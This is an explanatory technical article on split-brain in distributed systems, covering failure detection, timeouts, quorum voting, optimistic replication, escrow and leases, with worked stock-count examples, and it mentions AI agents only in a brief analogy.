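# Split-brain, leases and fencing: how separated nodes, and separated AI agents, are kept from both acting

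## Why a lost connection can leave two nodes in charge

A distributed system is a set of computers or processes, called nodes, that do a job together by exchanging messages over a network. Many such systems let only one node at a time, the leader, make changes on behalf of the rest. Usually at least one other node stands by to replace the leader if it fails. A network partition is a failure that leaves working nodes unable to exchange messages. If a partition separates the standby from the leader, the standby stops receiving messages, treats the leader as failed, and takes over while the leader is still running. Both nodes now act as leader, a state called split-brain, and both may change the same data. The same can happen with two AI agents (language models that run in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools) if each has authority over the same files or accounts.

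### Two leaders and one store

The smallest case has two nodes, a leader A and a standby B, which can both write to a shared store S, such as a database. Every second, A sends B a heartbeat, a short message that says only that A is running. If B receives no heartbeat for five seconds, it becomes leader. S records that 100 units of a product are in stock. Then only the link between A and B fails, so both nodes can still reach S and their customers.

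| Time | Event | Stock recorded in S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | B receives a heartbeat from A; the link then fails | 100 |
| 5 s | B's timeout runs out and B becomes leader | 100 |
| 6 s | A reads the stock to handle an order for 30 | 100 |
| 7 s | B reads the stock to handle an order for 50 | 100 |
| 8 s | A writes 100 − 30 | 70 |
| 9 s | B writes 100 − 50 | 50 |

Customers have bought 80 units, so 20 are left, but S records 50. Neither node received an error, and S carried out every request correctly. The record stays wrong even if the link comes back a second later. A single leader would have handled the two orders one after the other, which is the main reason to have one. With other data the damage is harder to spot. If S were a disk and the record a list of its free blocks, A and B could assign the same block to two different files, and one file would overwrite part of the other.

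Where each side keeps its own copy of the data, a partition can leave two conflicting histories. In October 2018, the code-hosting company GitHub lost the connection between two of its US East Coast sites for 43 seconds. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), its failover software moved the leading role for many databases to the West Coast while the East Coast databases still held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the west, including 954 in one busy group of databases. The failover software had a majority vote, so the case is milder than A and B both writing to S at will, but each coast now held writes that the other lacked, and GitHub's engineers could not simply switch back. Service stayed degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub lost no user data, though its staff had to reconcile some of the writes by hand.

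### What B can learn from silence

Nearly every system of this kind detects failures as B does. Chandra and Toueg describe the usual scheme in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). Each process regularly sends an "is-alive" message to all the others. If one process waits too long for another's message, it adds the silent process to a list of suspects. If a message from the suspect arrives later, the first process takes the suspect off the list and allows it a longer timeout.

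That last step is there because false suspicions are unavoidable. B knows only when messages arrive, and silence can have several causes. A may have crashed, it may be running very slowly, or the link may be dropping or delaying its heartbeats. B can safely take over only if A has crashed. Otherwise A may write to S at any moment, and B cannot check by asking, because the question and the answer would have to cross the same link. Waiting longer helps only if there is some limit on how long a message or a computing step can take. Theorists call a system without such limits asynchronous. In 1985, researchers proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that processes in an asynchronous system reach agreement if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg explain that this impossibility stems from the difficulty of telling a crashed process from one that is only "very slow".

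Google's *Managing Critical State*, a chapter on keeping large services reliable, describes a service that stored its files on pairs of servers, one leader and one follower, which monitored each other by heartbeat. A server that lost contact with its partner sent it a command to shut down and then took over its files. When the network slowed or dropped packets, both servers could time out and send the command. Both stayed active if neither command arrived, and both shut down if both commands arrived. The chapter calls this use of shutdown commands "conceptually unsound" and attributes the problem to choosing a leader with timeouts alone.

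### No timeout is right

A short timeout makes B take over from a healthy A more often, while a long one leaves customers without a leader for longer after a real crash. Researchers have measured this trade-off in Raft, a protocol in which a group of servers elects its leader by majority vote, and in etcd, a widely used database built on it. Shiozaki and Nakamura (2025), in *Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover in State Machine Replication*, stopped the leader of a five-server etcd group 1,000 times. With the default timeout of 1,000 milliseconds, the group took 1,171 milliseconds on average to detect the failure and 1,420 to have a new leader.

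They then cut the timeout to a tenth, or 100 milliseconds, and left the leader running. The group worked normally while a message and its reply took less than 100 milliseconds. As they raised the delay step by step to 200 milliseconds and lowered it again, the servers began to hold needless elections, and the group was out of service for about 15 minutes although no server had failed. With the default timeout, the same delays caused no trouble. The 100-millisecond timeout was deliberately extreme, and the servers were containers on one machine with artificial delays, but the mechanism is general. *BALLAST* (2025), a paper on tuning these timeouts, adds that operators often lengthen them to regain stability, which makes every later recovery slower.

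Lost messages have a similar effect. Suppose A sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds, ten heartbeats fit into one timeout, and the network loses each heartbeat independently with the same probability. Ten losses in a row then happen about once in 35 years at a loss rate of 10%, and about every three and a half minutes at 50%. Shiozaki and Nakamura cite measurements of loss between cloud regions that rose from 3% to 50% during congestion.

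A timeout can also adapt to network delay. Shiozaki and Nakamura's own method sets it to the average round-trip time plus two standard deviations, which cut the mean outage from 1,420 to 777 milliseconds. But when they suddenly raised the delay from 50 to 500 milliseconds, the timers still ran out on a healthy leader. No election followed, because etcd holds a preliminary poll first and the leader's heartbeats arrived during it. In Raft, a false alarm only causes a delay, because a server needs votes from a majority before it can lead. A and B rely on a timeout alone, so each false alarm results in two leaders.

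### Why the two cannot simply agree

A and B cannot solve this by confirming every change of leader with each other over a connection that can lose messages. The computer scientist Jim Gray showed why in 1978 with a puzzle called the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may catch. The first general proposes dawn, but will not attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second sends an acknowledgement, but will not attack without knowing that it arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some protocol worked, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals would attack. That number is at least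 one, because without any messages the second general never hears of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must attack even if it is lost. They would therefore attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that generals who are sure to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. They also show that each delivered message adds at most one level to this series, and that messages that may be lost can never produce common knowledge. Sending more messages improves the odds of acting together. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*,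 work through a version in which each message has a 10% chance of loss. If the first party sends its signal twice and then acts regardless, both act together with probability 0.99. A third copy would raise the probability to 0.999, but no number of copies would raise it to 1.

### Only the node that acts has to be sure

A and B can arrange for B to lead from noon and A to stop without getting stuck like the generals, because they need a weaker guarantee. The generals must both attack, whereas A and B must only avoid both acting with effect, and it does no lasting harm if neither acts for a while. So whichever node acts must be sure that no one else's action can take effect. The other node need not know this, and the two need not know that they agree.

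Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls the general rule the knowledge of preconditions principle. If a condition must hold whenever a node performs some action, then the node must know that the condition holds when it performs the action. In this technical sense, which requires no mind, a node knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible course of events that would leave the node with exactly the information it now has. Suppose that a node acts without knowing that the condition holds. Then the condition is false in some other course of events that would leave the node with the same information. The node's information determines what it does, so it would act there too, and the condition would not hold whenever it acts. Moses's example is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If the machine loses its connection to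 the bank, it must turn Alice away even though she has plenty of money, because a machine that paid her would also pay someone with an empty account.

Before taking over, B must know that no write by A can take effect in S from then on. Five seconds of silence can't establish this, because B hears nothing whether A is dead or still writing. A doesn't need to know anything, or even to have stopped, as long as its writes fail.

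A planned handover is a one-sided task, so it needs only one delivered message, even over the unreliable link that makes the generals' task impossible. A stops writing for good, waits until S has answered its last write, and sends B the message "stopped". B can lead as soon as the message arrives. A needs no acknowledgement, because nothing it does now depends on whether B received the message. If the message is lost, there is no leader until another copy from A arrives.

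If A is dead or unreachable, B needs another way to know that it can safely take over, and the classic remedies each provide one. B may hold the votes of a quorum, a group so large that no separate group of the same size can be backing A. A's right to lead may have been a lease, which expires on its own at a stated time. B may arrange for A's power to be cut. Or S may check a fencing token, a number that rises with each new leader, and refuse writes that carry a lower one.

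Moses proves the theorem for actions that a node's own state fully determines, and he notes that asynchronous systems need a variant of it. This restriction matters in practice because a server can stall between checking that it may write and writing, and what it knew at the check may no longer be true when the write reaches S.

Some designers accept a small risk instead of requiring certainty. Zamir and Moses show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the probability that the condition holds when a node acts equals the node's average degree of belief in it at that moment. Suppose a company accepts two leaders in one takeover out of 10,000. If B acts only on five seconds of silence, its evidence is the same every time, so A would have to be out of action in at least 9,999 of every 10,000 such silences, which few operators could show for their own network.

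### Safety and liveness

The cash machine that turned Alice away did nothing forbidden, but it was no use to her. Computer scientists distinguish safety from liveness. Safety means nothing forbidden ever happens, which for A and B means two leaders' writes never both take effect. Liveness means the system eventually makes progress, so sooner or later some node leads and the orders go through. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because the pair is perfectly safe if neither node ever writes and perfectly live if both always do.

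The 1985 result means that no design can guarantee both safety and liveness in an asynchronous system. Designs usually guarantee safety always and liveness only when the network delivers messages promptly. Raft runs on 2f + 1 servers, of which up to f may fail. Shiozaki and Nakamura explain that its servers never decide two different values, however late the messages are, but are certain to make progress only once messages have arrived within some time limit for long enough. Chandra and Toueg describe the same division for failure detectors. If the detector in a well-designed agreement protocol is continually wrong, the processes may never decide, but they will not decide on different values. A timeout can therefore prompt a node to try to take over, but permission to do so has to come from something else.

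Choosing safety can cause downtime. Google describes a database in which a primary server that could not determine the health of its secondary made itself unavailable and called an engineer. The design did not risk losing data, but it relied on engineers who were likely to be busy already with a wider network failure.

### Nodes that stop and nodes that misbehave

So far, A has at worst been dead, slow or cut off. In a crash failure, a process that has been working correctly stops. Practical protocols also allow for the process restarting later and for the network delaying, losing, repeating and reordering messages. Raft and most of the classic remedies are designed to handle only these failures. When a node sends false messages, through a bug or malice, it is called a Byzantine failure. Google's engineers describe such failures as less common and say they take comparatively more resources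 to handle.

Numbered writes and majority votes both depend on this assumption. A slow A that wakes up after B has taken over is out of date, but it still follows its program, so it labels its writes with its own number and steps down when it learns of a newer leader. A misbehaving A, however, could put B's number on its writes. Majority votes rely on each server voting only once per election. In a group of three nodes, A, B and C, two votes are enough to lead. If C votes for both A and B, each has two votes out of three, and the group again has two leaders, each properly elected according to its own records.

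## 1979–1986: Majority votes, and letting both sides act

### Votes on every change

Majority voting began as a way to keep several copies of one database consistent. A company with copies at several sites could send every change through one central site, but then all changes stop whenever that site is unreachable. Locking every copy before each change is worse, because any unreachable site stops all changes. In *A Solution to the Update Problem for Multiple Copy Data Bases* (1976), Robert Thomas, of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, proposed that the sites vote instead, with a change going ahead once more than half of them approve it. He published the scheme more widely as *A Majority Consensus Approach to Concurrency Control for Multiple Copy Databases* (1979).

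Thomas gives an example of what the vote has to prevent. A database holds three numbers, x, y and z, which are all 1 and must always add up to 3. One program wants to set x to −1 and y to 3, and another wants to set y to −1 and z to 3. Either change alone keeps the total at 3. If both go through, the total becomes 1 or 5, depending on which is applied last.

In Thomas's scheme every value carries a timestamp from its last change. A program reads the values it needs together with their timestamps, computes the new values and submits them all to one site. Each site that votes compares the timestamps in the request with those in its own copy. If any of the values has changed since, the site votes to reject. If none has changed and the site has no conflicting request pending, it votes OK and keeps the request on its pending list until it learns the outcome. If it does have a conflicting request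 pending, it either waits or votes PASS, depending on which request has priority. Enough PASS votes defeat a request, so two requests with half the votes each cannot block each other forever. No site may change a vote it has cast.

The sites don't all have to be running at the same time. A request can collect votes as it travels from site to site, so it makes progress whenever two sites can reach each other.

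### Why two groups cannot both win

Let V be the total number of votes, and let a quorum be any number of votes greater than V/2. When a partition splits the voters into two groups, the groups together have at most V votes. Two quorums would require more than V votes, so at most one group can have a quorum, and it's possible that neither does.

The same count shows that any two majorities share at least one voter, even if they formed at different times. Thomas's scheme relies on this to keep the sites from accepting two conflicting changes. If a majority approved each change, at least one site must have voted OK on both. When that site voted on the second change, it either still had the first on its pending list or had already applied it and updated the timestamps. The voting rule forbids an OK in either case. Thomas points out that the groups need not be majorities, as long as every two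 of them overlap.

Later the same year, Gifford (1979), in *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data*, gave the copies of a file different numbers of votes. A program needs r votes to read the file and w votes to write it, with r + w greater than the total, V. Every group of copies large enough to read therefore overlaps every group large enough to write, so any r votes include at least one copy with the newest version. The program can identify that copy by its version number, which rises with each write.

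The usual textbook form has a second rule, that 2w must also be greater than V, so that any two writes overlap. Gifford omitted it and noted that a write need not reach a majority of the copies. His scheme is still safe because a program must collect r votes to find the current version number before it can write. It therefore needs the larger of r and w votes, and if r + w is greater than V, the larger of them is greater than V/2. With five votes, r = 4 and w = 2, a partition that splits the votes 3/2 leaves neither side able to collect four, so neither can write. If programs could skip the read, both sides could write and create two different versions with the same number, so any system that allows this needs the second rule.

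Weights let an administrator decide which failures matter most. In one of Gifford's examples, a nearby server has two votes and two distant ones have one each, with r = 2 and w = 3. If each server is unavailable 1% of the time, a read fails about twice in 10,000 attempts and a write about once in 100, because every write needs the nearby server. If each server had one vote and r = w = 2, reads and writes would both fail about three times in 10,000, but every read would need to reach a distant server.

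### Votes for the right to run

Digital Equipment Corporation used votes to decide which computers could run at all. A VAXcluster joined up to 16 VAX computers and disk controllers into a system that felt to users much like a single computer. About 2,000 were in operation by early 1985, according to Kronenberg, Levy and Strecker's *VAXclusters* (1986). Every computer could write to the shared disks, as A and B can both write to S, and a lock manager spread over all the computers kept their writes from colliding. If a cluster split in two, each half would have its own lock manager, with no record of the other half's locks.

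Kronenberg and colleagues prevent this in the following steps:

1. The system manager gives each computer a number of votes and a first estimate of the quorum.
2. As computers join, the cluster software adds up the members' votes, V, and if necessary raises the quorum to at least (V + 2)/2. Rounded down, this is the smallest whole number greater than V/2.
3. If the members lose contact with one computer, they give it time to come back. The manager sets this reconnect interval, usually to about a minute, and some processes stall in the meantime.
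4. If the computer does not return, the others remove it and carry on, provided they still have a quorum. Otherwise the software suspends processes throughout the group until enough votes are present again.
5. If a removed computer comes back later, the others tell it to reboot.

The reboot matters because it clears the returning computer's memory, which is out of date. When a computer leaves, the remaining lock managers rebuild the list of locks from only those they hold, which releases all of the absent computer's locks. That computer may still have a record of an exclusive lock that now belongs to another. It may also have changes in memory that it has not yet written to disk, since the design lets a lock holder delay its writes until another computer wants the lock.

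The cluster software raises the quorum automatically but does not lower it when a computer disappears. Compaq's *OpenVMS Cluster Systems* (2002), a manual for the system's successor, says that the quorum falls only if an operator lowers it or shuts a computer down with an option for removing it. Suppose five computers with one vote each split into groups of three and two. If each group recalculated the quorum from its own members, the group of two would get a quorum of 2 and keep running alongside the other three. With the quorum fixed at 3, the group of two stops. But if one of the three then crashes, the remaining two also stop, even though no other computers are running.

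A wrong setting can defeat the scheme. If an operator tells each of two computers to expect only one vote in total, each calculates a quorum of 1. If they then start up while the link between them is down, each forms its own cluster.

### Even splits and tie-breakers

Here is the arithmetic for some small clusters, with one vote per node unless stated otherwise.

| Cluster | V | Quorum | Failure | Result |
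|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nodes | 5 | 3 | Split 3/2 | Three carry on, two stop |
| Four nodes | 4 | 3 | Split 2/2 | All four stop |
| Four nodes, one with two votes | 5 | 3 | Split 2/2 | The pair with three votes carries on |
| Two nodes | 2 | 2 | Either node crashes, or the link fails | Everything stops |
| Two nodes and a quorum disk | 3 | 2 | One node crashes | The other carries on with the disk's vote |

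Adding a fourth node with an equal vote to a three-node cluster doesn't let it survive more than one crash. Giving one of the four nodes an extra vote breaks the tie in a 2/2 split, but makes the cluster depend more on that node. The cluster can then survive the loss of any two of the other nodes, but if the node with the extra vote and one other crash, the remaining two stop.

With two nodes, no distribution of votes lets each node survive the loss of the other. Each would need more than V/2 votes, and together they would have more than V. With one vote each, the pair is less reliable than a single machine, because the service stops whenever either node is down. If each node is down 1% of the time, independently of the other, the service is down 1.99% of the time.

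The pair needs a third vote, which can come from a disk that both nodes can reach. The nodes have to work out which of them may count the disk's vote. According to Compaq, if the remaining node can tell that the other has shut down or failed, it counts the vote at once. After an unexplained loss of contact, such as from a broken link, it waits four times a set interval before counting the vote, which Compaq says is long enough to establish that the other node is no longer using the disk. With a three-second interval, the remaining node would pause for 12 seconds.

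The disk helps only if both computers have their own connection to it. If just one does, Compaq recommends removing the disk and giving its votes to that computer, because the disk's votes can never be available without that computer.

Linux clusters use the same formula. Alteeve's *Quorum*, a guide to building them, describes a three-node cluster that loses contact with one node. The isolated node has one vote out of three and usually shuts itself down. The other two form a new cluster and then try to force the missing node off, in case it is still running.

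### Letting both sides act

Under a majority rule, the smaller side of every partition stops working, and sometimes both sides do. Davidson, Garcia-Molina and Skeen's survey *Consistency in a Partitioned Network* (1984, journal version 1985) compares ways for databases to handle partitions, based on two competing goals, correctness and high availability. Pessimistic methods, such as voting, restrict what separated groups may do so that no conflict can arise. Optimistic methods let every group carry on, then repair the damage once the network recovers.

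The optimistic approach makes sense if conflicts are rare and easy to repair. Suppose a database has a million records, and during a partition each side changes 100 of them, chosen at random. On average, both sides change the same record 100 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 times, so about one partition in 100 produces a conflict. A majority rule would reject the smaller side's 100 changes every time. But real changes tend to cluster on a few popular records, which makes conflicts more likely.

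To repair the damage, the system must first find the conflicts. One method is to store, with each copy of a record, a list of how many changes each side has made to it, usually called a version vector. If A's copy has the counts (1, 0) and B's has (0, 0), B is behind and can take A's copy. If the counts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each side has changed the record without receiving the other's change, which is a conflict. Digital Review (1999) calls the many systems that accept changes at several copies and use such vectors "direct descendants" of Thomas's algorithm, which also introduced majority voting.

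The system must then resolve each conflict. The simplest rule also comes from Thomas. Sites in his scheme may receive approved changes in the wrong order, so a site applies a change only if its timestamp is newer than that of the value it would replace. This is safe in his scheme because the vote has already ruled out conflicting changes. Without a vote, the rule still makes all copies equal eventually, but it discards the older of two conflicting changes.

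Suppose the orders are again for 30 and 50 units, but A and B each keep a copy of the stock record. If the newer value replaces the older one, both copies end at 50, as S did. If A and B instead keep lists of sales and apply both lists, they get 100 − 30 − 50 = 20, which is correct. This works because subtractions give the same result in any order. But if A had sold 70 and B 60, the merged record would correctly show −30, meaning the company had sold 30 units it didn't have. Someone would then have to cancel orders, which may be impossible if the goods have already shipped.

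Later systems automated more of the repair. In the mid-1990s, researchers at Xerox built Bayou, a storage system for portable computers that were often disconnected. Each write came with a check and a procedure to run if the check failed. A meeting room booking might check that the room was still free at ten and otherwise try eleven. Writes stayed tentative until one server set their final order, so a user could see a booking move to another time.

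Dynamo, which Amazon described in 2007, stored shopping carts and other data. A typical setup kept three copies with r = 2 and w = 2, so r + w was greater than V. If some of the usual machines were unreachable, though, Dynamo wrote to others instead, and reads and writes were no longer certain to overlap. When two versions of a cart turned up, the shopping software received both and merged them. Items that customers had added were not lost, but items they had deleted could reappear. Amazon preferred this to stopping customers from adding items.

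*Optimistic Replication* (Saito and Shapiro, 2005) surveyed this family of methods, which let copies differ for a while and let users see inconsistent data. In 2011 Shapiro and others introduced the term conflict-free replicated data types for data structures whose copies can always be merged automatically. A counter of units sold is a simple case. Each side keeps two entries, one for A's sales and one for B's, and raises only its own. After the partition A has (30, 0) and B has (0, 50). To merge them, each side takes the larger number in each position, which gives (30, 50), or 80 units sold. The result is the same if a message arrives twice or late. The counter can't stop A and B from selling more than 100 units between them, because the copies merge only after the sales.

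### Dividing the stock in advance

A limit of this kind can hold during a partition if the two sides divide it up beforehand. O'Neil developed a closely related idea for a single database in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986). A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. If a long transaction locks the stock record until it finishes, every other sale has to wait. In O'Neil's method, the transaction instead sets aside the units it may need, and the database tracks the lowest and highest values the stock could still reach.

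O'Neil's example starts with a stock of 100. Transaction 1 sets aside 50, so the stock may end up between 50 and 100, depending on whether the transaction goes through. Transaction 2 asks for 50 on condition that at least 20 remain. The database refuses, because none would be left if both went through. Transaction 2 then asks for 20 on condition that at least 30 remain, and the database agrees, because the stock can't fall below 30. When transaction 1 asks for another 20, the database refuses, because the stock could then fall to 10, violating transaction 2's condition. Every request the database grants is therefore safe, whichever other transactions succeed or fail. O'Neil argues that this makes transactions across several computers practical even when messages are late or a line is occasionally down.

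A and B can likewise divide the right to sell while the link still works, a variant included in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. Say A may sell 60 units and B 40, and each keeps its own record of what it has sold. If the link fails, they never sell more than 100 units together, whatever the timing, and neither needs to know anything about the other.

Splitting the stock makes some sales fail even when there is enough to fill them. With the orders from the first example, A sells its 30 units, which leaves 70 in stock, but B must refuse the order for 50 because its share is only 40. A better split might have avoided this, but A and B have to choose the split before they know the orders.

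A and B can adjust their shares whenever the link works. To give B 20 units, A first cuts its own share from 60 to 40 and then sends B a message. This is the one-sided handover from the previous section, applied to part of A's right. B must recognise a repeated message so that it doesn't add the 20 units twice.

Division works for things that are countable and interchangeable. It also works for ranges, such as order numbers, with A using the even ones and B the odd ones. It doesn't help with an indivisible thing, such as a particular seat on a flight or the right to rewrite a whole file. And if A crashes, B can take over its unsold units only if it knows that A will sell no more of them, which it can't learn from A's silence.

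### What a majority leaves unsolved

A third voter, C, joins A and B. At 0 seconds the links from A to B and C fail, but A can still reach S. At 5 seconds B and C elect B as leader, with two votes out of three. A can no longer win an election, but if it checks every 10 seconds whether it can reach a majority, it may go on acting as leader until 10 seconds. For up to five seconds there are two leaders, although only B has a majority.

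In Thomas's and Gifford's schemes this does little harm, because the voters are the sites that hold the data. Every change needs their votes, so A's changes would fail. If A answered customers from its own copy without collecting r votes, it could give them out-of-date information, but it could not permanently change anything. S is different, because it has no vote. The election decides who leads the group of three, and unless S checks the result, it carries out A's writes as well as B's.

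Another problem is that a write already on its way can take effect after the program that sent it has gone. MIT's *Quorum Consensus* considers a program that fails partway through a write, when only some of the copies have recorded the new version. A later reader that finds the new version writes it to other copies, in effect completing the failed program's write. This is harmless in that scheme because the copies compare version numbers before recording anything. VMS clusters handled the problem for their own disks. Compaq says that when a computer leaves the cluster, the software makes sure that disk operations from before the change complete before any later ones.

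An ordinary network between A and S gives no such assurance. Suppose A is still the rightful leader at 4 seconds, when it handles an order for 30 units and sends S the new stock of 70, but the message is delayed. B takes over at 5 seconds, reads a stock of 100 at 7 seconds, handles an order for 50 units, and writes 50 at 8 seconds. A's message arrives at 9 seconds, and S records 70, although only 20 units are left. This would happen even if A had stopped at the moment B was elected.

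## 1989: Leases, or authority that expires

A lease is a right that ends at a stated time unless its holder renews it. If A leads under a lease, its leadership can end without anyone reaching A. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for a different problem, outdated copies of files. Gray and Cheriton worked at Stanford University on V, an operating system for networks of workstations. Each workstation kept copies of files from a server in a cache in its own memory so that it didn't have to fetch them again. When one workstation changed a file, the copies in the other caches were out of date.

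Earlier systems handled this in two ways. In some, a workstation checked with the server before every use of a copy, which was slow and kept the server busy. In others, the server sent every workstation with a copy a message about each change, which worked only if the message arrived. One version of the Andrew file system let a change go ahead even when the server could not reach a workstation. That workstation could then keep using its old copy until it next contacted the server, which might be ten minutes later.

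### What the holder may do

In Gray and Cheriton's scheme, the server sends a lease along with the file, for a term of perhaps 10 seconds. During the term, the workstation may read its copy without asking the server, and the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. A workstation that approves a change discards its copy. After the term, the workstation has to renew the lease before it uses the copy again, and it gets the new version if the file has changed.

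Their example is the typesetting program LaTeX. A workstation runs it and receives a 10-second lease on the program file. If the user runs it again five seconds later, the workstation uses its own copy. When someone installs a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one of them doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease expires and then makes the change. Meanwhile it grants no new leases on the file, since a steady stream of readers could otherwise delay the change forever.

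This kind of lease lets its holder read a file and temporarily veto other people's writes to it, so many workstations can hold one on the same file. A right to write or to lead has to be exclusive, so its grantor may have only one such lease outstanding at a time.

### Waiting in place of a message

Gray (1990) reduced the scheme to two conditions in his dissertation, *Performance and Fault-Tolerance in a Cache for Distributed File Service*. The server must not carry out a write while anyone who has not approved it holds an unexpired lease. A workstation may use its copy only while it holds a lease and has not approved a change. Both conditions can be met even if messages are lost, because the server can always wait for leases to expire and the workstation can always stop using its copy. Lost messages can therefore delay a write but cannot make the data inconsistent.

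Leases work the same way for a leader. Suppose A may lead only while it holds a lease from B, and B promises not to lead until that lease expires. A renews the lease every few seconds. If the link between them fails, the renewals stop, and B waits for the lease to expire before taking over. B doesn't need to hear from A again or find out whether it has crashed, because A agreed while the link still worked that its right to lead would end when the lease expired.

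The 1985 impossibility result applies to systems with no timing assumptions, and a lease adds one. According to *Ditto* (2026), a paper on reading replicated data, messages may still take any length of time, but the granter must treat the lease as expired only after the holder does. That requires clocks that either agree to within a known margin or run at nearly the right speed.

### The holder's share of the term

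The holder can't use the whole term that the server grants. Gray and Cheriton call the term at the server t_s, the time a message spends travelling m_prop, the time each end needs to process it m_proc, and the allowance for disagreement between the clocks ε. The term starts when the server issues the lease. Sending the message takes m_proc, the journey takes m_prop, and receiving it takes another m_proc, so the holder learns of the lease m_prop + 2·m_proc late. The holder's clock may also be as much as ε behind the server's, so the holder has to stop ε early. What remains is the effective term, t_c:

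t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

If a lease has a 10-second term, messages take 3 milliseconds to travel and 1 millisecond to process at each end, and the allowance for clock error is 100 milliseconds, the holder can use the lease for 10 − 0.005 − 0.1 = 9.895 seconds. If A leads under this lease and the link fails just after a renewal, A stops about a tenth of a second before B may start.

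With the same delays, a 100-millisecond term leaves the holder no time to use the lease. Gray and Cheriton point out that a term this short is worse than none, because writers must still wait for leases that no reader can use. Better clocks make shorter terms practical. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025), a paper on leases for Raft, reports an average clock error below 50 microseconds on Amazon servers. With an allowance of 0.1 milliseconds for clock error, a 100-millisecond term would leave the holder 94.9 milliseconds.

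### What a ten-second term saved

The formula also gives the amount of renewal traffic. If a workstation reads files R times a second, one renewal covers the read that prompted it and about R·t_c later reads. Renewal traffic is then 1/(1 + R·t_c) of what it would be with a lease term of zero, when the workstation asks before every read. Gray and Cheriton measured R as 0.864, so a term of 9.895 seconds gives 1/9.55, or about 10%.

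According to the 1989 paper, consistency checks made up 30% of the server's traffic when the lease term was zero. A 10-second lease cut those checks to a tenth, which reduced total traffic by 27%, to 4.5% above the level with leases that never expired. If ten workstations shared each file, a 10-second lease put total traffic 20% below the zero-term level and 4.1% above the level with unlimited leases. Terms much longer than 10 seconds would have saved little more.

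These results come from a model. For its inputs, Gray and Cheriton recorded the file accesses of one workstation while it recompiled V's file server. A single workstation can't conflict with itself, so they calculated the effect of sharing. They also replayed the recording through a simulated cache, and the result was close to the model's curve for unshared files. The model was slightly pessimistic because real programs read files in bursts, and a burst needs only one renewal. In a review also titled *Leases*, the MongoDB researcher A. Jesse Jiryu Davis complains that the evaluation is too many steps removed from reality for a modern journal, though he likes how the abstraction keeps out the noise of a full system.

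In his dissertation, Gray replayed three recorded workloads and found that 10-second leases cut consistency checks by 89% to 95%. The gain depended on caching file names and permissions too, because otherwise a workstation still had to contact the server to open a file. None of the recordings contained writes to shared files, and Gray had only partly built a file server that supported leases.

### Choosing the term

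A longer lease saves renewals but makes everyone else wait longer when the holder is unreachable. In Gray's simulation, lengthening the lease from 10 to 30 seconds reduced total traffic by less than 2% and tripled the longest wait. Short leases also reduce needless conflicts, where a writer must wait for approval from a workstation that has finished with the file. Long leases are more useful on a slow network. When a message and its reply took 100 milliseconds, Gray and Cheriton estimated that responses were 10.1% slower with a 10-second lease than with an unlimited one, and 3.6% slower with a 30-second lease.

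The server can choose a different term for each file. If many workstations keep changing a file, asking the server each time may create less traffic. Let R and W be each workstation's read and write rates, and S the number of caches that share a file when someone writes it. Gray and Cheriton found that a long enough lease reduces traffic only if 2R is greater than S·W. With 20 reads for every write, leases help only if fewer than 40 caches share the file. The formula assumes that one message from the server can reach all the leaseholders at once.

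Commands and program libraries are the opposite case, because nearly every workstation reads them and hardly anyone changes them. Gray and Cheriton suggested that the server regularly broadcast a lease extension for all such files. To change one, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to run out. It doesn't ask the leaseholders for approval or need a list of them.

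A leader's lease term has to fit the election timeout, which is how long the other servers go without hearing from the leader before they call an election. Davis and colleagues found in a simulation of Raft that making the two equal is usually best. A shorter lease makes the leader renew more often without letting the other servers replace it any sooner. If the lease is longer than the timeout, a newly elected leader has to wait for the old lease to expire. Production systems typically use timeouts of 1 to 10 seconds, and a 10-second lease in the database TiDB leaves it unavailable for 10 seconds after an election.

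LeaseGuard shortens this interruption. The new leader accepts writes at once and copies them to the other servers, but confirms them only after the old lease expires. It can also answer reads that don't depend on the few recent writes whose status is still uncertain. In a test, 99% of reads succeeded immediately after the election.

### Which clock errors are dangerous

Clock errors do harm only in one direction on each side. Gray and Cheriton list the four cases for a server and its clients, and they apply to any granter and holder:

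| Error | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Granter's clock runs fast | The granter may give the right to someone else while the holder is still using it |
| Holder's clock runs slow | The holder may carry on after the granter has given the right to someone else |
| Granter's clock runs slow | Others wait longer than necessary |
| Holder's clock runs fast | The holder stops or renews too early and sends extra messages |

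The clocks don't have to show the same time. At minimum, Gray and Cheriton require a known limit on drift, the rate at which a clock gains or loses time. The server can then grant a duration, such as "10 seconds", instead of an end time. Counting from the grant's arrival would be unsafe because the holder can't tell how long the grant took to reach it, so the holder counts from when it sent the request, which was certainly before the server answered.

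The drift limit determines how much longer the granter has to wait. *PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) gives the condition D_P(1 + ρ) ≤ D_A(1 − ρ), where D_P is how long the holder may act, D_A is how long the granter refuses everyone else, and each clock's rate is within a fraction ρ of the true rate. Suppose ρ is 1% and both sides count 10 seconds. A holder with a slow clock could take 10.10 real seconds to count them, while a granter with a fast clock could take only 9.90, which allows an overlap of 0.2 seconds. To prevent this, the granter has to count at least 10 × 1.01/0.99 seconds, or 10.21 rounded up.

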